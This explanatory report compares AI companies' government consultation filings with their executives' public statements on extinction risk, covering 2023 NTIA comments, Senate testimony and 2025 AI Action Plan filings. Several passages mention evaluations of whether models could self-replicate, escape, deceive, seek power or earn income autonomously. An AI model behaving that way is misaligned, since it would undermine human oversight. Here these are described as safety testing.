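# What AI companies tell governments in consultation filings, and what their executives say in public about AI risk

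## What is being compared, and what counts as a gap?

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) companies, have warned in public that the technology they build could cause human extinction. In the companies' filings to governments on AI policy, that warning is often missing, weaker, or replaced by a different one, such as a warning about a hostile state using AI for weapons. The filings give a different picture of the danger than the executives' public statements do, and observers disagree about why.

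The difference matters in practice because US policy now relies heavily on what the companies choose to do and disclose. In late September 2026, President Trump and technology executives signed a 308-word voluntary safety pact under which AI developers should follow safety protocols and monitor themselves. That same month, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had echoed a call to slow the technology down, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026).

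### Consultation filings and other places to talk about risk

A consultation filing is a company's written response to a government's public call for comments. In the United States, the call is often a request for information (RFI), which an agency issues before it makes policy. Responding is voluntary. The officials who will draft the policy read the filings first, and agencies commonly post them online. Companies may also publish their own filings before the agency does. Three days after one large AI consultation closed in March 2025, the government had received more than 8,700 comments and published none, but several companies had already posted theirs, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A filing is therefore a public document, and its drafters know that journalists, customers and rivals may read it.

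The law imposes a limited duty of truthfulness on filings. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code (*Statements or entries generally*) makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" give the government a materially false statement. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that the statement need not be under oath, and that it is "material" if it could naturally influence the official decision, whether or not it did. Individuals ordinarily face up to five years in prison, and organisations face fines that can reach $500,000 or more. Courts have convicted corporations of this crime.

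Section 1001 also covers concealing a fact, but prosecutors must then show that the accused had a legal duty to disclose it. A voluntary RFI does not seem to create that duty. So a company very probably breaks no law if its leaders believe that AI could kill everyone and it leaves this out of its answer. A company that denied any such risk would be more exposed to prosecution, but prosecutors would still have to prove that it knew the denial was false, which is hard when the denial is a forecast.

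Some critics think that even the duty not to lie has little force. In *Fighting Corporate Perjury*, Elizabeth Warren's presidential campaign accused Exxon of contradicting its own scientists' findings by telling the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2009 that the effects of climate change on public welfare were "almost non-existent". The campaign proposed a new crime of "corporate perjury" for false comments to regulators. But according to the Congressional Research Service, section 1001 already applies generally across the executive branch, so the complaint seems to be more about a lack of prosecutions than the lack of a law.

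Consultation filings are among the more formal settings in which AI companies and their executives discuss risk. Interviews are the least formal, because executives answer without a script and may exaggerate or misspeak. The author of an essay or blog post has time to weigh each word, but no official has asked for it. In oral testimony to a legislature, officials ask the questions and the witness is often under oath, which creates a risk of perjury. That risk is limited, because the Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead. Written testimony is also given to officials, but it is prepared in advance. A consultation filing is prepared just as carefully, but it usually carries the company's name and no individual's. Securities filings are the strictest setting, because US rules require public companies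 to tell investors about their most significant risks.

An interview and a filing are likely to differ somewhat in tone just because they are different forms. Essays and written testimony are better to compare with a filing, because people have time to revise all three.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The clearest record of what the executives have said is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by that day. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

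| Company | Signatories, with their titles on the list |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive; Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist; Mira Murati, chief technology officer; John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, co-founders |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive; Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist; Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer; David Silver and Ian Goodfellow, scientists |
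| Meta | No leaders at the time of release |

(AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Companies define it differently.)

The line about Meta comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which noted that the company's leaders had not signed the statement. Roose added that Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed either. A missing signature is weak evidence of what a person believes, but Meta is still a useful contrast because, if its leaders never gave the warning, its absence from the company's filings would not count as a gap.

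Google is a slightly harder case because Google DeepMind is only one part of the company, and Google answers government consultations under its own name. Two senior people from outside DeepMind also signed: James Manyika, senior vice-president for research, technology and society at Google and its parent Alphabet, and Marian Rogers Croak, a Google vice-president. The concern therefore extended beyond DeepMind, though two signatures do not establish that it was company policy.

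The sentence is deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he wanted to unite people who disagreed about the specific risks and about what to do. He also called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. The statement allows for disagreement by giving no probability, date or cause. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to engineer a plague could sign it, as could someone who fears loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It shows that these executives treated extinction as a serious possibility in 2023, but little else. A more detailed comparison requires their longer writings and remarks.

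### The call for comments on the AI Action Plan

The richest set of filings comes from one US consultation in early 2025. On 20 January, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to produce an action plan.

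The request for comments followed on 6 February, when the National Science Foundation issued its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office wanted to hear about "the highest priority policy actions" for the plan. In the notice, the administration said the plan was meant to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, and blamed Biden's order for imposing such requirements.

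Still, respondents could raise any relevant question of AI policy. The examples ranged from chips and data centres to export controls, and included "risks, regulation and governance" and "technical and safety standards". A company could have warned about extinction under one of these headings, even if the framing gave it reasons not to.

Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages. It had to name its filer and include a notice that the government might reuse the contents without attribution. Comments closed on 15 March 2025. The following month, the White House (2025) announced that it had published them. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, reports 10,068 responses on its site, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request.

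Few of these responses came from companies. The IAPP counted about 755 from companies, non-profits, academics and other organised respondents. The other 9,000 or so came from individuals, nearly all of whom raised the use of copyrighted work to train AI models. Leading AI developers filed only a handful of the 10,068 responses, so the total gives no statistical support to claims about those filings.

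One individual response helps settle what the format allowed. In *AI Action Plan RFI*, Davis, a programmer writing as a private citizen, used a single page to cite the 2023 statement, name Hassabis, Altman and Amodei among its signatories, and warn of "humans losing control of our own creations". Officials posted the letter with the rest, so neither the page limit nor the list of topics kept the extinction warning out. But Davis had no contracts to win or regulators to placate, so his letter doesn't show what pressures a company faces.

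### Omission, softening, translation and match

A filing and a public statement form a matched pair if they come from the same company at about the same time and address the same subject. Suppose an executive has written, "AI systems smarter than we are could escape our control and kill everyone." The company's filing might contain any of the following sentences, all of them invented.

| Result | Invented sentence from the filing |
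|---|---|
| Match | "Highly capable AI systems could escape human control, and human extinction is a possible outcome." |
| Softening | "Highly capable AI systems may sometimes behave in ways that their developers did not intend." |
| Translation | "Hostile states could use highly capable AI systems to develop biological weapons." |
| Omission | "Faster permits for power plants would help the country to lead in AI." |

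A softening keeps the same subject but describes the harm as smaller, less likely or further off. A translation may be just as alarming as the original claim, but it gives a different cause for the harm. The usual form is national-security framing, which presents AI risk as a matter of weapons, cyberattack, espionage and rivalry with China. An omission has to be judged across the whole document, so the sentence about power plants counts as one only if no other passage in the filing discusses the danger.

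Translation is the hardest of these to judge, because judging it requires a public statement that names a cause, and the extinction statement names none. If an executive has spoken mainly about engineered pandemics and the company then writes to the government about biological weapons, the company has not translated the claim. At most, it has softened the claim by not saying how many people might die. The same passage about biological weapons would be a translation if the executive's stated fear was an AI system that nobody could switch off.

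A softer or different claim can still be true. Hostile states may well seek biological weapons with the help of AI, and a company can believe this while also fearing losing control of AI.

### Claims about risk and requests for policy

A claim about what AI might do can appear without a request for government action, and vice versa. The extinction statement is a warning with no request. Hendrycks told Roose that a long menu of proposed interventions "dilutes the message". By contrast, the IAPP reported that the American Bankers Association used the 2025 consultation to ask for federal AI legislation, arguing that common standards would build trust in AI companies, a reason unrelated to human survival.

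Confusing what a company says about risk with the policies it requests leads to mistakes in both directions. A company might ask Congress for a single federal law mainly to override a patchwork of state laws (lawyers call this preemption), and a hasty reader could take the request as proof that the company is worried about catastrophe. Or a company might repeat its leader's warning in full in its filing and then ask only for cheaper electricity. It may be fair to complain that those proposals do not fit the danger the company describes, but that is different from complaining that the filing and the leader describe the danger differently.

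Companies also change what they ask for more easily than what they believe. In 2023, Altman supported government licences for the makers of the largest models. If his company later stopped asking for them, it may have changed its view of the risk, of licences, or merely of what a new administration would accept.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

Research on an older industry offers a model for this comparison. *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?* (Coleman, 2016) compared what companies told the EPA about the Renewable Fuel Standard, a federal mandate for biofuels, with what they told investors in their annual reports from the same period. It used 56 pairs of comments and annual reports from 36 companies. The 16 companies that opposed the mandate, mostly oil companies, named an average of 2.78 separate harms to themselves per comment to the EPA and only 0.87 per annual report.

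The other 20 companies, which favoured the mandate, served as a check. If companies simply talk more about effects on themselves in comments to regulators than in annual reports, these 20 should have done so too. Instead, they named fewer benefits to the EPA (0.21) than to investors (0.58). Meta can serve as a similar check for AI, although one company provides much weaker evidence than 20. The suspected gap for AI also runs in the opposite direction, because AI companies seem to be calmer with the government than their leaders are in public, whereas oil companies warned the regulator and reassured everyone else.

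Coleman sorted companies into opponents and supporters partly by the tone of their comments to the EPA. Companies with gloomy comments were therefore bound to be counted as opponents, which probably widened the measured gap somewhat. A study of AI companies would make a similar error if it compared an ordinary filing with an executive's most frightening remark from three years of interviews, because almost any document would seem mild beside it. Public statements should be chosen by their date and subject.

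The public statement and the filing should be close in date, ideally within weeks of each other. The 2023 extinction statement and a March 2025 filing are weak evidence of a gap on their own, because between them the presidency changed hands, the technology advanced considerably, and the signatories had time to change their minds. A public statement from early 2025 would be much better evidence.

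The statements being compared also have to be about the same subject, so the wording of the government's question matters. In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy put out another call, the *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked people to identify existing federal rules that hinder AI. Leaving extinction out of a response to that call means much less than leaving it out of a response to the broad call of February.

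Comparisons should also identify who is speaking. An executive's essay has one author, but a filing may carry only the company's name, and its drafters may never have shared the executive's fears. In that case, a difference between the two is still a gap in what the company has told its audiences, but it isn't by itself evidence that any one person has said different things to different audiences.

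Finally, establishing that a filing omits a warning requires reading all of it, including footnotes and appendices. News summaries are not enough. The IAPP's early round-up cited Anthropic's filing for its proposal to build 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, but readers could not tell from the article what else the filing said. Searching for the word "extinction" is not enough either, because drafters can describe the same event as a catastrophe or a loss of control. Some claims also appear in other documents that a filing endorses. ConocoPhillips, one of the companies in Coleman's study, told the EPA that it generally supported the comments of its trade association, which had called the government's timetable "infeasible".

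## Did the filings of 2023 and 2024 repeat the executives' warnings?

The filings mostly did not repeat the warnings. In June 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote to the US government about dangerous AI in much milder terms than the extinction statement their leaders had signed within the previous two weeks. President Biden was in office, and the agency they wrote to had asked about safety. The gap between the companies' filings and their executives' public warnings therefore existed before the change of government in 2025, though that change may have widened it.

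The companies were answering the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2023, NTIA (2023) asked which measures could assure outsiders that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". Comments closed on 12 June, and NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 of them. The reasons why powerful systems need checking were plainly relevant to a question about audits and tests, though respondents weren't obliged to discuss human extinction. They had almost two weeks to take account of the statement of 30 May. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank, cited press coverage of the statement in a footnote to its response.

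Officials elsewhere were already discussing the subject. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May, and the British government's account of the meeting lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. It does not record who raised them.

### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee (transcript in the committee's *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted a line Altman had published in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare", and asked what Altman's was.

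Altman said he expected a significant impact on jobs that would be hard to predict, described OpenAI's model GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said he was optimistic about the jobs of the future. He did not return to the continued existence of humanity, partly because the question was worded in a way that strongly encouraged an answer about employment.

But another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, soon told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal let Altman reply. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He also said that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong".

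The phrase "significant harm to the world" is softer than "extinction", because it could also describe a long recession. Two weeks later, Altman signed a statement that used the word "extinction". He had been answering a live question about his own fears when he used the softer phrase, so the difference can't be explained by a milder colleague drafting on his behalf.

Altman's proposed remedies suggested a graver danger than his description did. He asked for licensing and testing of models above a capability threshold, and told Senator Richard Durbin that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, was a precedent for global rules. Later in the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that some people in AI might, deliberately or not, use it to kill everyone, and to say what rules they would write. Altman's answer included testing whether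 a model could copy itself and escape into the wild, which there is little reason to test unless loss of control is a real possibility.

Altman's written testimony for the hearing stayed closer to existing products. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described how outside experts had tested GPT-4 for problems such as false information, hateful content and help with "conventional and unconventional weapons". He also described a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could carry out "certain autonomous actions". He mentioned artificial general intelligence mainly when describing OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that it benefits all of humanity.

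### OpenAI's comment and Altman's written answers

The best public counterpart to OpenAI's NTIA filing is *Governance of superintelligence*, a post published on the company's site on 22 May 2023, three weeks before the filing. Both are about how governments should oversee the most capable AI systems. In the post, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the possibility of existential risk was a reason not to wait for problems before acting.

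Yet OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) never uses the words "extinction", "existential", "AGI" or "superintelligence". In its strongest passage, OpenAI wrote that the "scale and severity" of risks would grow with the models' capabilities, particularly with a malicious user or "if the model is not properly aligned with human values". OpenAI therefore mentioned misalignment, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, but did not say how badly it might end. At most, it said that future models might pose "significant risks to public safety", a phrase that also covers much smaller disasters than extinction. The comment is another example of a warning that was softened, in this case considerably, but not omitted.

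OpenAI requested strict policies. It supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and suggested that developers might need a licence before creating one. It also raised the idea of licensing requirements for the companies that supply the computing power. Someone who read only these requests might well have guessed that OpenAI feared something worse than it had described.

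Ten days after the filing, Altman answered written questions from four senators. Most of the questions were about copyright, children's safety and legal liability, but two were broad enough that he could have given almost any warning in reply. Senator Kennedy asked what Congress should consider in regulating AI, and Senator Durbin asked which guardrails would minimise the potential risks. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) gave both senators the same five paragraphs, which did not mention extinction.

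Much of the passage on licensing matches the NTIA comment almost word for word, including the list of industries that already need licences (air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking). The company's filing and the chief executive's personal answers evidently drew on the same text. An executive's name on a written document is therefore weak evidence that he would say the same things unprompted.

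OpenAI had told the Commerce Department's NTIA that licensing was justified partly by the risks to public safety. The equivalent passage for the senators omitted those risks, and Altman said only that future models would probably be more capable than models already shown to be safe. Three weeks after signing the extinction statement, he gave the Senate a slightly weaker account of the danger than his company had given NTIA.

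Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's long technical report on the model's risks, with his answers, and OpenAI had pointed NTIA to the same report. It has a section on risky emergent behaviours, such as a tendency to seek power. An official who followed the reference could have found something close to a loss-of-control concern, but OpenAI did not tell officials about it directly.

### Anthropic's comment and Amodei's testimony

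Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) did use the word "existential", which OpenAI avoided. In a survey of existing tests, the company wrote that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, was "spearheading an effort to detect existential risks from AI". It noted that ARC's work was at an early stage, then moved on. The passage did not mention that Anthropic's chief executive had just publicly ranked these risks with nuclear war.

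The filing is much more specific about how things might begin to go wrong. Anthropic said it had worked with ARC since November 2022 to assess whether its models could "survive and spread", that is, copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. It proposed testing whether models could "upload themselves to the internet and generate income", design weapons or launch cyberattacks. It also named deception and autonomy as critical risks from advanced AI.

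A specialist would recognise these as early steps in a scenario where people lose control of an AI system, but an official new to the subject might not, because Anthropic never described the later steps. It did write that the unforeseen risks of new models could rise "to the level of national security concerns". Anthropic therefore mainly softened its executives' warnings, and to some extent translated them for government by using national security as the measure of severity.

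As with OpenAI, the requests were more forceful than the description of the risk. Anthropic wanted the government to do the following:

- require outside experts to attack a model and look for flaws (known as red teaming) before its release;
- have developers register large training runs with their national government in advance, with 10^26 arithmetic operations as a plausible starting threshold;
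- halt the deployment of any model that exceeded a risk threshold without sufficient safeguards.

Anthropic protected its own interests in places, for example by opposing rules that would make developers liable for every harm. But it also proposed a mechanism for stopping its own products, which a company playing down the danger to escape regulation would be unlikely to do. Fear of provoking new rules is therefore a poor explanation for its restrained language in June 2023.

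The public post that accompanied the filing, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, was no more alarming than the filing. At the end, Anthropic wrote that AI "could have transformative effects in our lifetime" and that the company wanted those effects to be positive. In this case, the company's policy documents were mild whether they addressed officials or the public, and its franker views were in a separate essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, which the filing links to.

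Dario Amodei was far more direct on 25 July 2023, when he testified to the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman. He warned that within two to three years AI might allow many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Over the longer term, he said, sufficiently powerful and autonomous systems might threaten humanity. His policy requests overlapped heavily with the filing's, which also included a regime of testing and auditing and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.

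Within two months, Anthropic gave NTIA a technical account of dangerous capabilities and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Senate an explicit warning, both prepared in advance. This counts against the theory that Anthropic was hiding frightening claims from officials in general. The two statements could instead differ because NTIA had asked numbered questions about accountability, or because the Senate had invited Amodei himself to speak.

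### Google's comment and the extinction statement

Google also responded to NTIA, less than two weeks after Demis Hassabis and other leaders of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement. Because the statement is so short, it can't be compared with the filing as closely as in the other cases.

Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* reported that the company wanted "a hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central body such as NIST would inform the agencies that already regulate particular industries. The libertarian magazine much preferred this to the licensing scheme suggested by executives at OpenAI and Microsoft. Coverage of what Google wanted regulators to do doesn't show whether it also warned them of a catastrophe, so it is evidence of Google's policy position but not that the company left out such a warning.

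In *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues compared the three companies' positions more broadly, using their filings, blog posts, testimony and research papers. A few of the proposals on which the companies differed are below.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Google and DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or registration requirements | Supported | No position found | Supported |
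| Independent review before training | Supported | Supported internal review | Supported registration of large training runs |
| Mandatory disclosure of test results | Supported | No position found | Supported |
| A global regulator like the IAEA | Supported | No position found | No position found |

Wei and colleagues spent nine person-hours on the search and caution that an empty cell means only that they found no statement. Even so, leaders of all three companies had signed the same sentence about extinction, but the companies did not ask for the same rules. A company's position on licensing therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether its leaders fear extinction.

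In May 2023, DeepMind also published research on testing models for extreme dangers, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, which Anthropic's NTIA filing links to. People inside Google were therefore writing openly about extreme risks in the same weeks, whatever the company chose to tell NTIA.

### OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act

A week after the NTIA deadline, *Time* magazine reported, based on documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation. This seemed to be a much starker contradiction. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a category that carried strict legal duties. *Time* noted that some of the changes the company sought were included in the draft that the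 European Parliament approved in June 2023.

OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views, so it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft Act at the time. It said the Act had changed a great deal since then, and that it still supported the EU's aim of making AI safe.

The story is good evidence that OpenAI resisted a particular set of rules, but weaker evidence that it described the danger differently to different people. The paper predated Altman's Senate testimony by eight months, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. The paper was also about existing products, whereas Altman's public fears were about far more capable future systems. Someone can consistently believe that GPT-3 is fairly harmless and that a later system might kill everyone. Altman drew a similar distinction in the Senate, where he proposed licensing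 only models above a threshold.

The remaining valid criticism of Altman is that his public appeals were too broad. "Please regulate us" sounds like support for regulation in general, but OpenAI wanted only some kinds. Altman did not entirely hide this. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the remark within days.

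### Two subjects from 2024

NTIA's next major AI consultation, in early 2024, was about models with openly available weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A developer can't take weights back once it has published them, so a company worried about catastrophic misuse had an obvious chance to say so. Google (2024) recommended treating "open" and "closed" as ends of a spectrum, and wrote that release decisions meant "weighing potential benefits against potential risks". It used its own Gemma models, whose weights it gives away, as an example. The DeepMind leaders had signed the statement about ten months earlier, and it didn't mention open weights, so there is no good public statement to compare this filing with.

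The letters the companies sent to politicians about SB 1047 are a closer match. The California bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The letters were formal, written in advance and addressed to the people making the decision, though they were not consultation filings.

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author to oppose it. He argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate the most advanced models because AI is important for national security and American competitiveness. A month earlier, Altman had published an article in the *Washington Post* on whether democracies or authoritarian governments would control the future of AI. Both men presented AI largely as a contest between nations, so the letter and the article come closer to matching.

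In Anthropic's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that August, Amodei himself wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain, and warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. This warning was in line with what he had told the Senate about biological attacks, but he did not base his case on his longer-term fear for humanity as a whole. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

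## What did OpenAI tell the White House while Sam Altman warned about superintelligence?

OpenAI sent the White House two long filings in 2025. Neither mentioned superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field), human extinction or the chance of people losing control of an AI system. Altman and OpenAI both wrote publicly about superintelligence that year. Altman's essays early in the year were mostly optimistic, so they differed less from the first filing than the 2023 extinction statement would suggest. The difference was much larger in the autumn, when OpenAI published a post about "potentially catastrophic" risks ten days after sending the government a filing that was mainly about electricity.

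### The filing of March 2025

OpenAI submitted its comments on the AI Action Plan on 13 March 2025. Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, who signed the filing, wrote that America's AI sector was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI invoked the contest with China in all five groups of proposals, which covered state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. Even on copyright, it argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American companies lost the right to do so, "the race for AI is effectively over".

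Most of what OpenAI wrote about risk is in its proposal on state laws. It suggested a partnership between AI companies and the federal government on "a purely voluntary and optional basis". A company that joined would tell the government about risks and new capabilities, and would deal with a single office overseen by the Commerce Department, perhaps a reimagined US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested advanced models. In return, the government would give the company classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from some liability. That protection would include preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models (the most capable ones). OpenAI's example of such rules was California's vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

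This scheme gives companies an incentive to cooperate, because one that stayed out would presumably remain subject to state law. But a company that joined would escape state rules like those in SB 1047, which were meant to prevent catastrophic harm, and OpenAI did not propose a binding federal rule to replace them. It wrote only that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be accountable when they don't. In 2023, OpenAI had supported mandatory licences for the most capable future models, but the March filing does not include that request.

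OpenAI named four dangers in its 2025 filing: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), economic espionage by China, and foreign AI models with hidden back doors. It used the phrase "significant risk" once, about building on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that Beijing might compel to cause harm. When OpenAI wrote to NTIA in 2023, it had applied that phrase to future models in general and had also raised misalignment. In 2025 it used the word "aligned" for countries, infrastructure and workforces, but never for the aims of an AI system.

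OpenAI could have found room for a sentence on misalignment. It filled all 15 pages that the rules allowed, but used some of them for savings plans for training electricians and priority orders for gas turbines. A better defence of the omission than lack of space is that the White House had asked for priorities, and a company might believe in a danger and still have nothing urgent to request. The omission is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI wanted from the government in 2025 than of what it believed.

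### The passages OpenAI took from Altman's essay

*Three Observations* (2025), an essay Altman published on his blog on 9 February 2025, is the best public counterpart to this filing. It appeared three days after the call for comments opened and 32 days before OpenAI responded. The filing was evidently drafted with the essay at hand, because several sentences are nearly identical. Comparing the two shows what the company kept, changed and dropped when it addressed the government.

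Altman's observations are about the economics of AI. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If each further step in intelligence took ten times the resources of the previous one, for example, the third step would cost 100 times as much as the first, which would be a poor investment if the steps were equally valuable. But Altman also claimed that the value of intelligence to society grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises. If so, the value would eventually exceed the cost, and he saw no reason for investors to stop. He also wrote that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year.

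In the filing, OpenAI called its version of these claims "three scaling principles".

| Altman's essay, 9 February | OpenAI's filing, 13 March |
|---|---|
| Intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run" a model | Same sentence |
| More money brings "continuous and predictable gains" | More investment "will continue to make it better and more capable" |
| Price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, with a 150-fold drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o | Same figures in almost the same words |
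| Value of rising intelligence is "super-exponential in nature" | Same claim, now introduced with "We believe" |
| "No reason" for the growth of investment to stop soon | "No reason" for advances in AI's abilities to stop soon |
| No claim about how quickly AI overtakes people on tests | New claim: the typical time has fallen from 20 years to one or two |
| AGI means roughly human-level work on complex problems in many fields | AGI named several times but never defined |
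| Authoritarian governments may use AI to control their people | Same concern, with China as the main example |
| The balance of power between capital and labour may need "early intervention" | Left out |
| Some "limitations related to AGI safety" will be unpopular | Left out |

The most interesting change is a new prediction that AI will keep catching up with people at an increasing rate. The prediction reuses the words "we see no reason", which Altman had used about investment. Someone worried about losing control of AI could cite the same trend as grounds for alarm, since it leaves less time to learn how to control each new system. But OpenAI presented it to the White House as good news, writing that AGI would create "a flywheel of more freedom leading to more productivity".

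OpenAI also added a threat that Altman had not mentioned. It wrote that people's freedom to benefit from AGI needed protection not only from autocratic powers but also from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". In the essay, Altman had said that public policy on AGI mattered a lot, and had accepted that there would be trade-offs between safety and individual empowerment.

In the safety passage that they dropped, Altman wrote that there would "likely be some major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety", without saying what these would limit or what harm they would prevent. In the same sentence, he argued for moving towards more individual empowerment as AGI approached. He did not mention extinction, superintelligence or AI systems escaping human control anywhere in the essay. The danger he described most clearly was mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, and on that subject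 the filing and the essay largely match. The omission is therefore small, even though this pair is the closest in date and wording.

Altman (2025) had gone a little further in January, writing in a post called "Reflections" that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and that it was important "to act with great care". The post was mostly about the "glorious future" that Altman expected, and it did not describe a catastrophe. OpenAI told the White House about AGI but not about the aim of superintelligence, although its filing links to an older essay by Altman, *The Intelligence Age*, in which he wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days".

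### Altman's return to the Senate

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) reported that this was his first appearance before Congress since May 2023, and that he stressed that American AI should not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a "notable shift in posture" by Altman and some other industry leaders.

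Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), repeats all three principles from the March filing, including the claim about speed, which was not in his essay. The filingContained language from Altman's blog, and his testimony then repeated language from the filing, so the essay, filing and testimony are not three independent accounts of what OpenAI and its chief executive thought.

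The testimony includes a warning that the filing lacks. Altman told the senators that "AGI's full potential won't be realized unless it's safe", and that the abilities behind scientific breakthroughs would also create "new risk areas", which he did not identify. He also said that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", and that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI while President Trump was in office. A legislator who had never heard of the extinction statement would have learned that AGI was close and somewhat risky, but would probably not have guessed that Altman had once ranked the danger with nuclear war.

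His unscripted answers were a little more cautious. According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Senator John Fetterman said that some people were worried about AI and asked Altman to address "the singularity", the point at which technology begins to improve itself faster than people can follow. Altman replied that he was "incredibly excited" but also cautious, and that he felt small next to the technology. He said that AI tools were starting to help create their successors and that people had to approach this new era "with humility and some caution". He expressed uncertainty but did not name a harm, though Fetterman's question had given him an easy opportunity to do so.

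In written questions, Senator Roger Wicker reminded Altman that he had predicted AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and asked whether governments should ban superhuman persuasion. Altman described OpenAI's guardrails and said that the purpose of an AI assistant was "to assist humanity, not to shape it". He neither repeated the prediction nor said whether he wanted a ban. This is one of the clearest cases of an executive avoiding his own public warning in a written reply to an official who had quoted it to him.

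Altman's policy positions closely matched those in the March filing. In a written answer to Senator Maria Cantwell, he praised OpenAI's work with the US AI Safety Institute as a "voluntary partnership" on national security risks. Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the industry needed standards from NIST. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), the other three said yes and Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for state AI laws or some form of federal preemption. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but said that one federal approach with a "light touch" sounded great to him.

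At the hearing, Senator Gary Peters recalled that Altman had told him privately the previous year, in Peters's office, that AI could eliminate upwards of 70 percent of jobs. Altman didn't dispute this and replied that the speed of the change might set AI apart from earlier technologies. OpenAI's March filing had discussed work mainly as a matter of training people for new jobs in an AI economy. If Peters remembered correctly, Altman's private forecast was much starker than what OpenAI later told the White House in writing, though the forecast was about jobs and not human survival.

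### Altman on superintelligence in June 2025

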